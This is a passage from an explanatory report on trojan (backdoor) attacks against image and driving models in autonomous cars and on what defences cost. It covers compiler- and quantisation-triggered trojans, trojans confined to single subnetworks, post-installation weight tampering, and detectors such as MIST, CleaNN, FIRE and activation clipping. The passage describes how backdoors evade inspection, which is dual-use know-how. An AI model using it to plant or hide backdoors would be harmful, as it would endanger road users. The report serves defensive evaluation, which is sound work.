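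Another suggested defence, which takes very little computation, is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantising them. This moves many of the stored numbers up or down by one, which disrupted the trojan in two CIFAR-10 models without noticeably reducing clean accuracy. With somewhat more noise, however, the trojan came back, because the noise undid the changes that had hidden it at full precision. A carmaker that doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so it can't tell directly whether it has added the right amount of noise.

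### Trojans that appear after compilation

A compiler translates a model into instructions for a particular chip. It merges and reorders operations so the model runs faster, which slightly changes how the results are rounded. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

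Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, compared three ordinary models before and after compilation, using three compilers and two kinds of hardware. Compilation changed the models' scores by less than about one part in a million, and every model gave the same answers to 100 test images, so a developer would reasonably conclude that compilation was harmless.

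The researchers then built models in which these tiny differences switched on a trojan. Across six models, the trigger had no effect before compilation and worked every time afterwards. The compiled models gave the same predictions as the originals on every clean test image, so comparing their outputs on those images would not have exposed the attack. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two other detectors found nothing in the models before compilation.

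Compilation is harder to deal with than quantisation. A compiled model usually has no backward pass, so the inspector can't run a gradient search on it. Converting it back to an ordinary model doesn't help either, because the trojan depends on the order of the compiled operations. The carmaker could use a compiler the attacker didn't expect. But Chen, Peng and colleagues found that the attack often carried over to other compilers and hardware, although they didn't test it on a car's chip.

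The researchers also searched 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face for triggers that compilation had created by accident, and found them in 31. The search started from inputs for which the model's two highest scores were almost equal, so a tiny change could change the answer. Such triggers are much less useful to an attacker than a sticker that works on almost any stop sign.

### Networks that change while the car is driving

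A "SuperNet" is a network that contains many smaller ones that share weights. It lets a car use a large, accurate subnetwork when driving slowly through a storm and a smaller, faster one on a clear day, without loading a new model each time it switches. A SuperNet can contain up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks, so nobody can inspect them all.

Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) showed in *VillainNet* that a trojan can be almost confined to one subnetwork. They tested two SuperNets on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with a coloured square as the trigger. The headline attack success rate is about 99%, but the rates for individual target subnetworks ranged from 75.0% to 99.9%. In most tests, the trigger had little effect on the small, medium and large subnetworks used for comparison. In a clear exception on CIFAR-10, a trojan meant for another subnetwork also worked 72.3% of the time in the largest one.

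An inspector who picks subnetworks at random will therefore usually pick harmless ones. To estimate how many an inspector would have to try before finding one with signs of the trojan, the researchers attacked one of the SuperNets on GTSRB in 12 ways and sampled 1,000 subnetworks each time. In one case, four of the 1,000 showed signs of the trojan, so an inspector would have to try 250 on average. In another case, 67 did, and the average was 15. Over all 12 cases, the mean number of tries was 66, compared with one for an ordinary trojan that affects every subnetwork.

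#### What "66 times the compute" means

If inspecting one subnetwork takes 34 minutes, inspecting 66 takes about 37 hours and costs 75 dollars at the rental price assumed earlier. That is inconvenient for a carmaker but hardly prohibitive, and the car itself needs no extra computing power. A few well-hidden trojans raise the mean, and in half of the cases the inspector would need about 30 subnetworks or fewer.

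However, 66 inspections don't show that the SuperNet is safe. If one subnetwork in 66 reveals the trojan, an inspector who tries 66 at random has a 63% chance of finding one of them:

1 − (65 ÷ 66)⁶⁶ = 0.63.

For a 95% chance, the inspector needs 197, which take almost five days on one card.

The real number could also be much higher, because Oygenblik and colleagues used the actual trigger rather than a detector to get this figure. They counted a subnetwork as detectable if its attack success rate was unusually high compared with that of a clean SuperNet. In one of the 12 cases, 66 subnetworks counted as detectable, although the trigger worked on at most 8.53% of images in any of them. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger would probably miss a trojan that weak.

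Georgia Tech's January 2026 news release *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* claims that checking a system for VillainNet takes 66 times the computing power and is not feasible. It also claims that the attack can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI. The experiments support neither claim. They tested image classifiers built as SuperNets and did not involve a vehicle.

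A carmaker also decides which subnetworks the car may use, so it doesn't have to sample at random. If it allows only 20, it can inspect them all in about 11 hours and have the car's software block the rest. This probably costs the car little flexibility, since Oygenblik and colleagues expect cars to choose mostly from the subnetworks with the best trade-off between speed and accuracy.

### Inspecting an update by comparing it with the old model

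A carmaker that updates its own model has an earlier version that it trusts, unlike the buyer of an unknown model. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) uses that version as a reference. Its method, MIST, tests whether an update has changed the model's internal features more than a clean update would.

It works in three steps:

1. Split the original, trusted training data in half, train a model on one half and fine-tune it on the other. Repeat this with 15 different splits to see how much an honest update changes a model.
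2. Run clean test images through the old and new versions of the car's model. For each class, make a histogram of the values in the last convolutional layer and measure how far it has moved.
3. Compare these movements with those from the 15 honest updates, and flag the new version if they are too unusual.

The "spectrum" in the paper's title is this histogram. It has nothing to do with the spectral signatures described earlier.

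If the classes varied independently, the score in the third step would be

score = Σ ((movement of class c − average honest movement) ÷ standard deviation)².

Suppose honest updates move the histogram for stop signs by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. An update that moves it by 0.20 is five standard deviations from that average, so this class alone adds 5² = 25 to the score. With 43 classes, an honest update should score about 43 in total, and the method raises an alarm above 77. The full version also accounts for classes that tend to move together.

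Pasini and colleagues tested ResNet18 networks on four datasets against eight attacks. For each dataset, they used ten clean updates and about ten trojaned ones per attack. MIST classified 95% of the updates correctly on average, compared with 75% for the best of three existing detectors. On GTSRB, MIST made no mistakes, while Neural Cleanse raised a false alarm on seven of the ten clean models. On a dataset of faces, MIST's accuracy was only 86%. MIST has an advantage in this comparison because it uses a trusted earlier model and the other detectors don't.

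MIST raised no false alarms on the 40 clean updates in this test, but a method that wrongly flags 7% of clean updates on average would still pass all 40 about one time in twenty. When the researchers put an extra clean update between the trusted model and the one they tested, average accuracy fell to 89%, mainly because of more false alarms. On GTSRB, MIST apparently flagged two of the ten clean updates. A carmaker that sends out monthly updates would have to rebuild the reference regularly.

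The researchers don't report a running time, but preparing the reference takes about as much computation as 15 ordinary training runs, or 7.5 hours for a sign classifier that takes half an hour to train. After that, running the 12,630 GTSRB test images through both versions takes about 13 seconds at 0.5 ms per image in each version, which is far faster than a trigger search. For a large driving model that takes weeks to train, the preparation would take months of computation.

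MIST also can't help with a purchased model if the buyer has neither a trusted earlier version nor the original training data. All eight attacks were existing ones, so the results don't show how well MIST would work against an attacker who tried to keep the histograms from changing. Because MIST compares each version with the one before, a trojan that gets past the check once becomes part of the next reference.

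### Weights that change after installation

An intruder who gets into a car's computer can alter the model after every inspection is over. Qi, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Subnet Replacement* (2021) that changing a limited number of weights in a finished model is enough to add a trojan. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a version of the same work, describes an altered part that stays inactive on ordinary images.

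Protection against this kind of tampering is cheap because the car doesn't have to understand the model. It only has to notice that the file has changed. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single weight gives a completely different number. Carmakers can use hashes in three ways:

- **Signed updates:** The carmaker computes the hash of the new file and signs it with a secret key. The car checks the signature before it installs the file.
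- **Secure start-up:** Each time the computer starts, a small program that nobody can overwrite checks the next piece of software before running it. That software checks the next piece, and so on up to the model.
- **Periodic hashes:** While the car is driving, its computer hashes the weights in memory again and compares the result with the approved value.

The figures in the table are based on one processor core hashing 1 GB per second, which is realistic for a chip with built-in SHA-256 instructions. Without them, hashing could take several times as long. The last column shows how long one full check takes if the computer spends 1 ms on it per frame at 30 frames a second.

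| Model | Size of the weights | Hashing in one go | Hashing for 1 ms per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign classifier, 11 million weights at 8 bits | 11 MB | 11 ms | 0.4 s |
| The same classifier at 32 bits | 44 MB | 44 ms | 1.5 s |
| Perception system, 100 million weights at 8 bits | 100 MB | 100 ms | 3.3 s |
| Large driving model, 7 billion weights at 8 bits | 7 GB | 7 s | 3.9 minutes |

Checking even the perception system adds only a tenth of a second to start-up. While the car is driving, the check's 1 ms per frame fits easily into the 13.3 ms left over in the earlier example, and reading 30 MB a second uses very little of the memory's bandwidth. For the large driving model, though, an intruder could have almost four minutes between checks to change some weights and restore them. An intruder who controls the main operating system could also switch off the check or fake its result, so the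 check should run on a separate, protected processor.

Hashes and signatures prove that the car is running the approved file, but they don't show whether that file contains a trojan. They also give no protection if an intruder steals the signing key.

The carmaker should therefore sign a model only after inspecting it, and the signature should cover the exact quantised and compiled file that the car will run, along with the list of permitted subnetworks. The signature ensures that the car runs what the inspector approved, but if the inspector missed the trojan in the stop-sign classifier, the car can catch it only when the sticker comes into view.

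## Which defences can run alongside the model in the car?

Several published defences are probably light enough to run alongside a small model such as a sign classifier. By a rough estimate, the lightest add less than 1% to the classifier's computation. But of the defences in this section, only CleaNN comes with timings from an embedded board, a small computer built into a machine. Without special circuits, CleaNN took longer per image than the 13.3 ms available in the earlier example of a car. Some of the other defences make the classifier misread ordinary signs more often, or work only if a separate check first picks out the suspicious signs.

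### CleaNN, a defence designed for small computers

*CleaNN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the buyer has a trojaned model's weights and a few hundred clean, unlabelled images, but no training data. It checks each image before the model classifies it, then checks the model's internal features just before the last layers.

For a GTSRB image of 32 by 32 pixels, the check on the picture works like this:

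1. Cut the picture into 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels.
2. Convert each patch into frequencies.
3. Rebuild each patch from a few patterns taken from clean images.
4. Mark the patches whose rebuilt version differs unusually from the original.
5. Blank out the marked patches and pass the picture to the classifier.

The conversion is the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. For pixel values xᵢⱼ it computes

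F(u, v) = C Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ cos[uπ(i + ½) ÷ 4] cos[vπ(j + ½) ÷ 4],

where C is a constant that depends on u and v. A plain patch gives a large F(0, 0) and zeros elsewhere, while sharp detail gives large values at high u and v. Javaheripi and colleagues found that a watermark trigger contained far more of this detail than clean images. A plain sticker may not, and they expect that some physical triggers will get past the frequency check.

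The defence approximates each new patch by a weighted sum of only five patterns from a "dictionary" of 1,000 clean patches in frequency form. It picks the pattern that best matches the patch, subtracts that pattern's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains until it has used five. Clean patches resemble those in the dictionary, so five patterns reproduce them well.

Suppose each patch had only two numbers, the dictionary held the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the defence could use only one pattern per patch. A clean patch of (5, 0.2) would become (5, 0), with an error of 0.2. A patch from the edge of a sticker, (4, 4), would become (4, 0), with an error of 4.

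The check on internal features works similarly. For GTSRB, it compresses the features to 85 numbers and rebuilds them from 80 of 420 dictionary entries. The remaining layers then process the rebuilt features. Because these contain less of the trigger's effect, the classifier can often still predict the true label.

#### How much is the false-alarm guarantee worth?

Javaheripi and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the false alarm rate. Let e be the rebuilding error of a patch, a list of d numbers, with average μ and covariance Σ on clean images. The test computes

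distance = (e − μ) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)ᵀ.

With one number per patch, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. CleaNN marks a patch if the distance exceeds a threshold ε². Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, gives

share of clean patches marked ≤ d ÷ ε².

A picture counts as suspicious if it has at least one marked patch. If p is the limit for one patch, then for 64 patches

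false alarm rate per picture ≤ 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴.

To keep false alarms at 1% per picture, p can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/64), or 0.016%, which is about one clean patch in 6,400.

The formula treats the patches as independent, although a shadow or scratch usually crosses several of them. This matters very little, because the chance that at least one patch raises a false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, and 64 × 0.0157% is still 1.0%.

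The threshold is a bigger problem. The distance of clean patches averages d, so a threshold that guarantees 1% has to be about 6,400 times the average, and many triggers would probably stay below it. The threshold that the researchers list for GTSRB is 0.0005, for which the inequality allows a false alarm rate of 100%. (If that number is really the permitted share of marked patches, the limit is 3.2% per picture.)

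The simple inequality also assumes the carmaker knows μ and Σ exactly. The full version adds a term of about d ÷ N, where N is the number of clean patches used to estimate them. The researchers set aside 430 clean GTSRB images, or 27,520 patches. If d is 48 (16 frequencies in each of three colours), the extra term alone allows 0.17% per patch, or about 11% per picture, however high the threshold. Neither version covers conditions missing from the reference images, such as snow.

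The researchers also assume that the two checks miss triggers independently, which could mislead a carmaker more than the first independence assumption. They calculate the attack success rate by multiplying the shares of triggers that the two checks miss. If each check misses 10%, the product is 1%. But if both miss the same small, faint stickers, the true rate is 10%, and an adaptive attacker would look for such a sticker. A carmaker should therefore test the two checks together.

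#### What CleaNN achieved in tests

| Images and trigger | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean accuracy before defence | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, white square | 99.4%, 0.0% | 96.5% | 94.7% |
| GTSRB, Firefox logo | 99.8%, 1.7% | 92.6% | 83.5% |
| Faces, square | 93.5%, 0.0% | 74.9% | 70.1% |
| Faces, watermark | 58.6%, 0.0% | 74.9% | 41.4% |

On GTSRB, clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points with the square and by 0.4 points with the logo, so false alarms were rare. The classifier read nearly as many signs correctly with the square trigger as without it, which is a very good result. The logo result is weaker. CleaNN stopped the watermark attack every time, but the classifier still gave the wrong answer for more than half of the faces, so an attack success rate of 0% does not show that the classifier handles triggered images correctly.

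The researchers describe the square and the logo as physical attacks, but they added both to the corner of existing images. A real sticker's apparent size, angle and brightness change as the car approaches. They did vary the square's size, from about 0.4% to 14% of the image, and recovered accuracy was lower for large squares, which cover part of the sign.

#### Is it fast enough?

Preparing CleaNN for GTSRB took 11 seconds on an Nvidia TITAN Xp graphics card. Matching patches and features to the dictionaries takes about 18 million multiplications per image. With additions included, that is about 3% of the 1.1 billion operations assumed earlier for one pass through a small sign classifier. CleaNN ran more slowly than this count suggests because each match depends on the previous one, so a graphics processor can't do all 80 feature matches at once.

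Javaheripi and colleagues measured 11 images a second on the processor of a Jetson TX2, an older embedded board from Nvidia, and 28 on a server's graphics card. That is 91 ms and 36 ms per image, both well above 13.3 ms. They therefore built circuits for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can configure for a single task. The FPGA did the dictionary matching up to 10 times as fast as the ordinary processors and up to 18 times as fast as the graphics processors. If the whole defence sped up as much, an image might take between 2 and 9 ms, which is under 13.3 ms.

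The published charts show the FPGA's throughput and efficiency only relative to other hardware, so they don't give its latency or energy use per image. The power figures are estimates from the design software. A carmaker would have to build and measure the circuits to tell whether they suit a car.

UC San Diego's news release *CleaNN* (2020) presents the method as a real-time defence for cars and drones, though the experiments included neither. The method could plausibly run in real time with the FPGA, but the ordinary embedded processor couldn't keep up with a 30-frame-per-second camera.

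Special circuits can save even more if two networks share computation. In *GERALT*, Chen and Ray built an FPGA system that detects adversarial changes to traffic signs, not trojans. A small detection network processes the image first, and the classifier continues from that network's internal features instead of processing the image again. The system ran about three times as fast as standard designs, without losing classification accuracy. A trojan detector could use the same arrangement, but the results don't show how many triggers it would find.

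### FIRE subtracts the trigger's effect

Ahlers and colleagues base their defence, FIRE, on the observation that a trigger often shifts a model's internal features by roughly the same amount in every picture. Write h(x) for the features of image x after a chosen layer and T(x) for the image with the trigger. The shift is

b = h(T(x)) − h(x),

and FIRE repairs a suspicious image by subtracting the shift from its features:

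repaired features = h(T(x)) − b.

The remaining layers then classify the repaired features. A car doesn't know b, because it never sees the same sign with and without the sticker. FIRE therefore combines two estimates:

b₁ = average features of suspicious images − average features of clean reference images

b₂ = average features of suspicious images − average features of altered copies of those images

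b = ½b₁ + ½b₂.

It makes the altered copies by changing the colours and blurring the picture, which usually damages a trigger more than the sign itself.

Suppose the classifier has two internal features and the trigger adds 6 to the first. Clean reference images average (3, 3). A stop sign without a sticker has features (1, 5), so the stickered sign has (7, 5). Blurring removes most of the trigger's effect, which gives (2, 5). From this single image, FIRE calculates

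b₁ = (7, 5) − (3, 3) = (4, 2)

b₂ = (7, 5) − (2, 5) = (5, 0)

b = (4.5, 1).

The repaired features are (2.5, 4), closer to the true (1, 5) but still inaccurate. The error comes mostly from b₁, which mixes the effect of the trigger with the difference between a stop sign and an average sign. After many suspicious signs of different kinds, their average approaches (9, 3) and b₁ becomes (6, 0). The combined estimate is then (5.5, 0), and the repaired stop sign has features (1.5, 5).

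#### The first sign may be the only one

FIRE improves as it processes more triggered images. Ahlers and colleagues report the recovered accuracy for the first and tenth triggered images. The last column shows a separate experiment in which they knew the trigger, calculated b from 100 pairs of images, and used the best of five layers.

| Trigger on GTSRB | First image | Tenth image | Trigger known |
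|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 76.5% | 87.0% | 96.5% |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 34.6% | 61.9% | 95.6% |
| Slight warping of the image | 20.3% | 42.3% | 96.1% |
| A different trigger for each image | 71.2% | 61.9% | 84.1% |

Subtracting the shift works well when the shift is known, so the hard part is estimating it. FIRE also has to find the right layer. It tries all five in order and accepts the first repair that changes the classifier's answer, even if repairing a later layer would have worked better.

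If an attacker needs only one stickered sign at one junction, the figures for the first image matter most. On CIFAR-10, with the same type of network, recovered accuracy averaged only 22% at the first image and 73% at the tenth.

A car's camera captures the same sign in many successive frames, so ten triggered images could arrive in a third of a second. But those frames all show a stop sign, so b₁ would stay near (4, 2) in the running example no matter how many arrived. Ten different signs would not change this, because the trojan in the example works only on stop signs. Ahlers and colleagues also tested a version that uses b₂ alone, which would avoid this problem. It worked less well than the combination on CIFAR-10, where the trigger appeared on many kinds of object.

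If one car in a fleet collected enough triggered images, the carmaker could estimate the shift and send the estimate to the other cars. They would then have a good estimate before reaching the sign, unless they had already passed it.

#### FIRE needs a detector

FIRE relies on another method, such as SCALE-UP, to flag the image first. Ahlers and colleagues tested the effect of wrongly flagging clean images. When 10% of the flagged images were clean, average recovered accuracy at the tenth image fell by 1.2 percentage points, and when 20% were clean, it fell by 4.3.

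In a car, nearly all flagged images would be clean. If one sign in a million carried a trigger and the detector had a false alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about 10,000 clean signs for every triggered one. The average of the flagged images would then be close to the clean average, so b₁ would be close to zero and FIRE would correct too little when a real trigger appeared. It could also change the correct labels of some clean signs. The published tests don't cover this situation. Restarting the estimate for every sign would avoid the dilution, but would also lose the information from earlier triggers.

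FIRE took 11 to 27 ms per image on an A100, and 11.5 to 14.2 ms on GTSRB, not counting the detector's time. Processing the original image, the altered copy and repairs at all five layers takes roughly four and a half passes, or 5 billion operations. At the speed measured on the Jetson AGX Orin, the arithmetic would take about a third of a millisecond. Software overhead probably accounts for most of the time measured on the A100, and a version written for a car could avoid much of it.

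### Lite-BD shrinks and restores the picture

FIRE needs access to internal features, which a supplier may not provide. Lite-BD, from Miah and Bi, needs only the classifier's answers and no clean reference images:

1. Classify the original image.
2. Shrink the image by a random factor, enlarge it with a network trained to restore detail, and classify the result. If the label changes, use the new label.
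3. Otherwise, split the restored image into frequency bands, remove one band at a time and classify each version. If a label changes, use that version after sharpening or smoothing it. If several labels change, choose the version that lost the highest frequencies, because this does the least damage to the sign.
4. If no label changes, treat the original image as clean.

Shrinking the image blurs a trigger's pixels into their surroundings. The network that then restores the image has learned what ordinary images look like, so it tends to restore the sign without the trigger. Trigger patterns spread over the whole image often survive shrinking, but removing frequency bands helps against them.

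Miah and Bi tested two restoring networks, Real-ESRGAN and SwinIR. These are the GTSRB averages across ten attacks:

| | No defence | Real-ESRGAN | SwinIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.3% | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| Attack success rate | 87.6% | 20.0% | 27.7% |
| Recovered accuracy | Not reported | 68.0% | 62.3% |
| Time per image | Not applicable | 0.09 s | 0.08 s |

Lite-BD loses clean accuracy because it treats any change of label as evidence of a trigger, and every clean sign has several chances to change label. If there were ten versions of each sign, and each version changed the label of a different 1% of clean signs, the defence would spoil 10% of correct answers. The loss varied greatly between models. With Real-ESRGAN, clean accuracy was 95.8% for one trojaned model and 61.3% for another.

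Without a defence, the classifier could read at most 12.4% of triggered signs correctly, because the attack succeeded on the rest. The Real-ESRGAN version correctly reads at least 56 more in every hundred triggered signs, but misreads about 11 more in every hundred clean ones. It reduces total errors only if more than about one sign in six carries a trigger, while for SwinIR the threshold is about one in 20. A wrong answer chosen by an attacker is probably more dangerous than an ordinary mistake, but triggers on real roads would be far rarer than either threshold. It would make more sense to run Lite-BD only on signs that another check has flagged.

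For patches, recovered accuracy was also much lower on the road signs in GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. With Real-ESRGAN it was 44% on GTSRB and 91% on CIFAR-10, and with SwinIR it was 52% and 90%.

Lite-BD is far faster than ZIP or SampDetox, but its 80 ms is still six times the spare time per frame, so the car would have to check each sign in only a few frames. Average times ranged from 20 to 180 ms depending on the attack, probably because the first stage removes some triggers. Clean images, which are the most common, normally go through both stages and so may take the longest.

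#### Simpler and more complex alternatives

ShrinkPad, the quick method that shrinks the image and adds a border, gave a recovered accuracy of 4% to 92% on GTSRB in tests by Ahlers and colleagues, including 27% for a patch. In Miah and Bi's tests, it reduced average clean accuracy on GTSRB to 8.2%, which makes the classifier useless. Their tests used a different type of network, which may not have worked well with the border. A carmaker can't assume that even a simple change to the image is harmless without testing it on its own classifier.

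*BDFirewall* (2025) describes a more elaborate purifier that removes suspected triggers in one step per stage instead of the many steps of a diffusion model. It also explains why ZIP can look fast in some comparisons. ZIP's software packs 64 small images into one large picture and purifies them together, so the time per image is low when 64 are waiting. A car usually has only one or two signs in view, but it would still have to purify the whole large picture each time.

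### Defences that add almost no computation

Two other defences make small changes to the model before installation. The changed model then handles every image, so the car doesn't need a detector.

*Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) adds one layer to the model and leaves the rest unchanged. The layer replaces each internal feature with a weighted sum of all the features at the same position in the image. With suitable weights, it can pass on the features of the sign and suppress those of the trigger.

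The carmaker has to find these weights without knowing the trigger. For each clean training image, the method therefore looks for a small change that pushes the classifier towards its second most likely answer. It uses this change as a stand-in for the trigger and adjusts the new layer so that the classifier still gives the true label. Zhu and colleagues used labelled clean images equal to 5% of the training set, or about 1,960 for GTSRB.

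In a standard ResNet-18 for small images, the inserted layer acts on 512 features at each of 16 positions. It needs 512 × 512 × 16 = 4.2 million multiplications and about as many additions, less than 1% of the arithmetic in a forward pass. If a pass takes 0.5 ms, that is about 4 microseconds of extra arithmetic. An engineer could probably avoid even that by merging the layer into the convolution that follows it.

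Zhu and colleagues tested eight attacks on three datasets, including GTSRB, but their measures don't include recovered accuracy. They combine the other two measures into

score = [1 + drop in attack success rate − drop in clean accuracy] ÷ 2,

where a negative drop counts as zero. In the running example, a defence cut the attack success rate from 96% to 10%. If clean accuracy stayed the same, this defence would score 0.93 out of 1, although the car would still misread two in five stickered signs. A defence that did nothing would score 0.5.

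A later version, *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025), uses the trojaned model's prediction to choose how the new layer filters the features. The car has to finish one pass through the model before filtering, then repeat at least the layers after the filter. The extra computation would be small if the filter sits near the end of the network, and close to a full pass if it sits near the start.

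#### Limiting how strongly neurons respond

Triggers often produce unusually large internal features, because the trojan has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, put a cap on each feature:

capped feature = min(feature, cap).

The procedure sets the caps using 50 clean images. It keeps the classifier's scores on those images close to the originals while reducing the largest lead that any class can gain over the others on any input. The model's weights stay the same, and the car makes only one extra comparison per feature.

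On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced the success rate of a patch trigger from 99.4% to 2.2%, with recovered accuracy of 83.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.4%. A faint chessboard pattern was much harder to stop because it makes the features only slightly larger than usual. Recovered accuracy for that pattern averaged 52% and varied widely between runs. Clipping also lowered the accuracy of a model without a trojan from 91.4% to 87.5%, so even cars whose models had never been attacked would lose accuracy.

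Wang and colleagues reduce these problems by running both the original and the capped network. They compare the lead of the original network's answer in each:

drop in lead = lead in the original network − lead in the capped network.

Suppose the original network gives the stickered stop sign a score of 14 for "80 km/h" and 4 for "stop", a lead of 10. In the capped network, the scores are 5 and 4, so the lead drops by 9 to 1, but clipping alone would still output "80 km/h". If the drop on clean images averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.8, a drop of 9 is far outside the normal range. The method therefore flags the image, rules out "80 km/h" and uses the capped network's next choice, "stop".

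With this comparison, recovered accuracy rose to 86.0% for the patch and 67% for the chessboard. Clean accuracy without an attack was 89.0%. The second network adds one forward pass, or 0.5 ms for a cropped sign in the earlier example. There is ample time to run it alongside a sign classifier, but not alongside the 20 ms perception system.

### Should the car reject a suspicious sign or correct it?

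Ahlers and colleagues object to rejecting images because a car can't ignore a road sign. This objection is strongest when the car has no other way of knowing about the sign. If a stored map also shows a stop sign, the car can still stop without the camera's label.

Correction can do more harm than rejection when the alarm is false. Wang and colleagues set their detector to flag about 0.5% of clean images, so a car that passes 200 signs an hour and checks each once would have about one false alarm an hour. Rejection would lose that sign's label, while correction could replace it with a wrong one, because the method rules out the original answer even when it was right. Since real triggers would be rare, most corrections in a car would follow false alarms.

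Published results do not always make clear whether a defence discards suspicious inputs or classifies them correctly. The flowchart in *CleaNN* shows the defence discarding suspicious samples, yet the paper also reports how often the classifier recovers the true label. Discarding every triggered sign gives an attack success rate of 0%, but also a recovered accuracy of 0%. A carmaker has to decide which response it will use and test that one.

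A third option is to give the planner both labels and a warning. If the original label is "80 km/h" and the corrected label is "stop", the car could slow down gently and check the sign again in later frames. Braking hard for every disputed sign would be dangerous on a motorway and would let an attacker stop traffic with stickers.

*TrustVLA* (2026) describes a two-step defence for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. A light check of the model's internal features runs on every frame, and a search for the trigger's location, which needs more computation, runs only when the check flags a frame. The threshold for flagging is based on clean recordings alone. The paper reports separate timings for the two steps and includes 95th and 99th percentiles for some models, which are more useful for a car than averages.

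### How the methods compare

The numbers of extra passes are estimates based on how each method works. The recovered accuracies come from different classifiers and attacks, so small differences between them mean little.

| Defence | Extra passes through the classifier | Access needed | Clean images needed | Hardware used for timing | Recovered accuracy with a patch trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
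| CleaNN | None, but up to 80 matching steps in sequence | Internal features | 430, unlabelled | Jetson TX2, server processors, FPGA | 94.7% for a square, 83.5% for a logo (GTSRB) |
| FIRE | About 1 to 3.5, plus a detector | Internal features | 100, though about 10 may be enough | A100 | 76.5% at the first image, 87.0% at the tenth (GTSRB) |
| Lite-BD | One for each altered version, plus a restoring network | Inputs and answers | None | Not stated | 44% or 52% (GTSRB) |
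| ShrinkPad | None | Inputs and answers | None | A100 | 27% or 6%, in two separate tests (GTSRB) |
| Neural Polarizer | Less than 0.01 | Weights | 5% of the training set, labelled | No embedded timing found | Not among its measures |
| Activation clipping | Almost none | Weights | 50, labelled | No embedded timing found | 83.6% (CIFAR-10) |
| Clipping with comparison | 1 | Weights | 50, labelled | No embedded timing found | 86.0% (CIFAR-10) |

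CleaNN has the best recovered accuracy on road signs and is the only method timed on an embedded board. It would be the natural choice for a carmaker willing to add an FPGA. Clipping with comparison looks more practical on an ordinary driving computer, because it needs just one extra pass and includes its own detector. Its figures here come from CIFAR-10, so a carmaker would first have to test it on road signs.

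A sealed camera unit rules out most of these methods. Even Lite-BD and ShrinkPad, which don't need the weights, alter the picture before it reaches the classifier, so the supplier would have to install them.

A search found no 2025 or 2026 timings of trojan defences on embedded boards, although some may exist. Even for defences that run on servers, timings are often missing or incomplete, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate trojan defences. When the reviewers timed many defences themselves, some took longer on clean models than on trojaned ones, and three didn't finish within ten hours.

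CleaNN's timing on the Jetson TX2 is the best direct evidence, and it is six years old. Newer boards are much faster, but CleaNN runs many small steps in sequence, so it may not speed up as much. A useful test would run each defence on a current board while the driving software uses the same memory and processor, and would record the time for the slowest images as well as the average.

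## Do the defences work on real driving functions?

There is little evidence that the defences work on real driving functions. Most results so far come from classifiers that assign one label to a small picture. A car also has to find objects in a full camera frame, follow lanes, choose a path and control its speed. When researchers put trojans into lane and object detection models, the standard repairs failed. Two of the best-known detection methods couldn't run on the lane models because they only work on models that sort inputs into classes. Simple checks on the whole car, such as comparing the camera model's output with a map, could catch some of these trojans with very little computation.

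### From one label to boxes, curves and paths

A cropped sign is an easy case for a defence because another model has already found and centred the sign, so a sticker fills a fair share of the picture. In a full frame, a distant sign may be 20 pixels wide and its sticker only two. A trojan in the object detector can also make it miss the sign, in which case no crop reaches a defence on the sign classifier.

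False alarms also increase with the size of the image. CleaNN tests 64 patches in a cropped sign, so wrongly marking one clean patch in 6,400 causes a false alarm in about 1% of clean pictures. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains 129,600 patches of the same size, so the same error rate would wrongly mark about 20 patches per clean frame on average.

The output changes as well, and with it the meaning of a successful attack.

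| Function | Output | What a trojan can do | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign classifier | One label | Change the label | Attack success rate |
| Object detector | Boxes, each with a class and a score | Hide, invent or relabel objects, or produce too many boxes | Detection accuracy, time per frame |
| Lane model | Curves | Bend the lane | Angle between true and predicted direction |
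| Driving model | Path and speed | Lead the car elsewhere | Share of journeys diverted |
| Controller | Steering or acceleration command | Overreact to a signal | Crashes, distance over the lane line |

"Target class" has a clear meaning only in the first row and part of the second. Neural Cleanse searches for one trigger per class, and STRIP checks whether the label stays the same. FIRE and Lite-BD treat a changed label as evidence that they have removed a trigger. A lane model's curve moves slightly with every change to the image, so a developer would first have to decide how many degrees count as a changed output.

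Some methods can be adapted. ODSCAN, described earlier, already searches object detectors for triggers. For a lane model, an inspector could look for the mask and pattern that

maximise (average angle between the original and the new lane) − λ · (sum of all mask values).

However, a suitable pattern can also bend the lanes that a clean model detects, so the inspector would need several clean lane models to learn how small a pattern must be to count as suspicious.

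### A trojan in lane detection

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, poisoned up to 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public set of road pictures. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones in an unusual arrangement. They trained four lane models of different designs and measured

α = arccos[(g · p) ÷ (|g| |p|)],

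where g is the arrow from the car to the true end of its lane and p is the arrow to the predicted end. An angle of zero means a correct prediction.

| Lane model | Untampered model, cones present | Trojaned model, no cones | Trojaned model, cones present |
|---|---|---|---|
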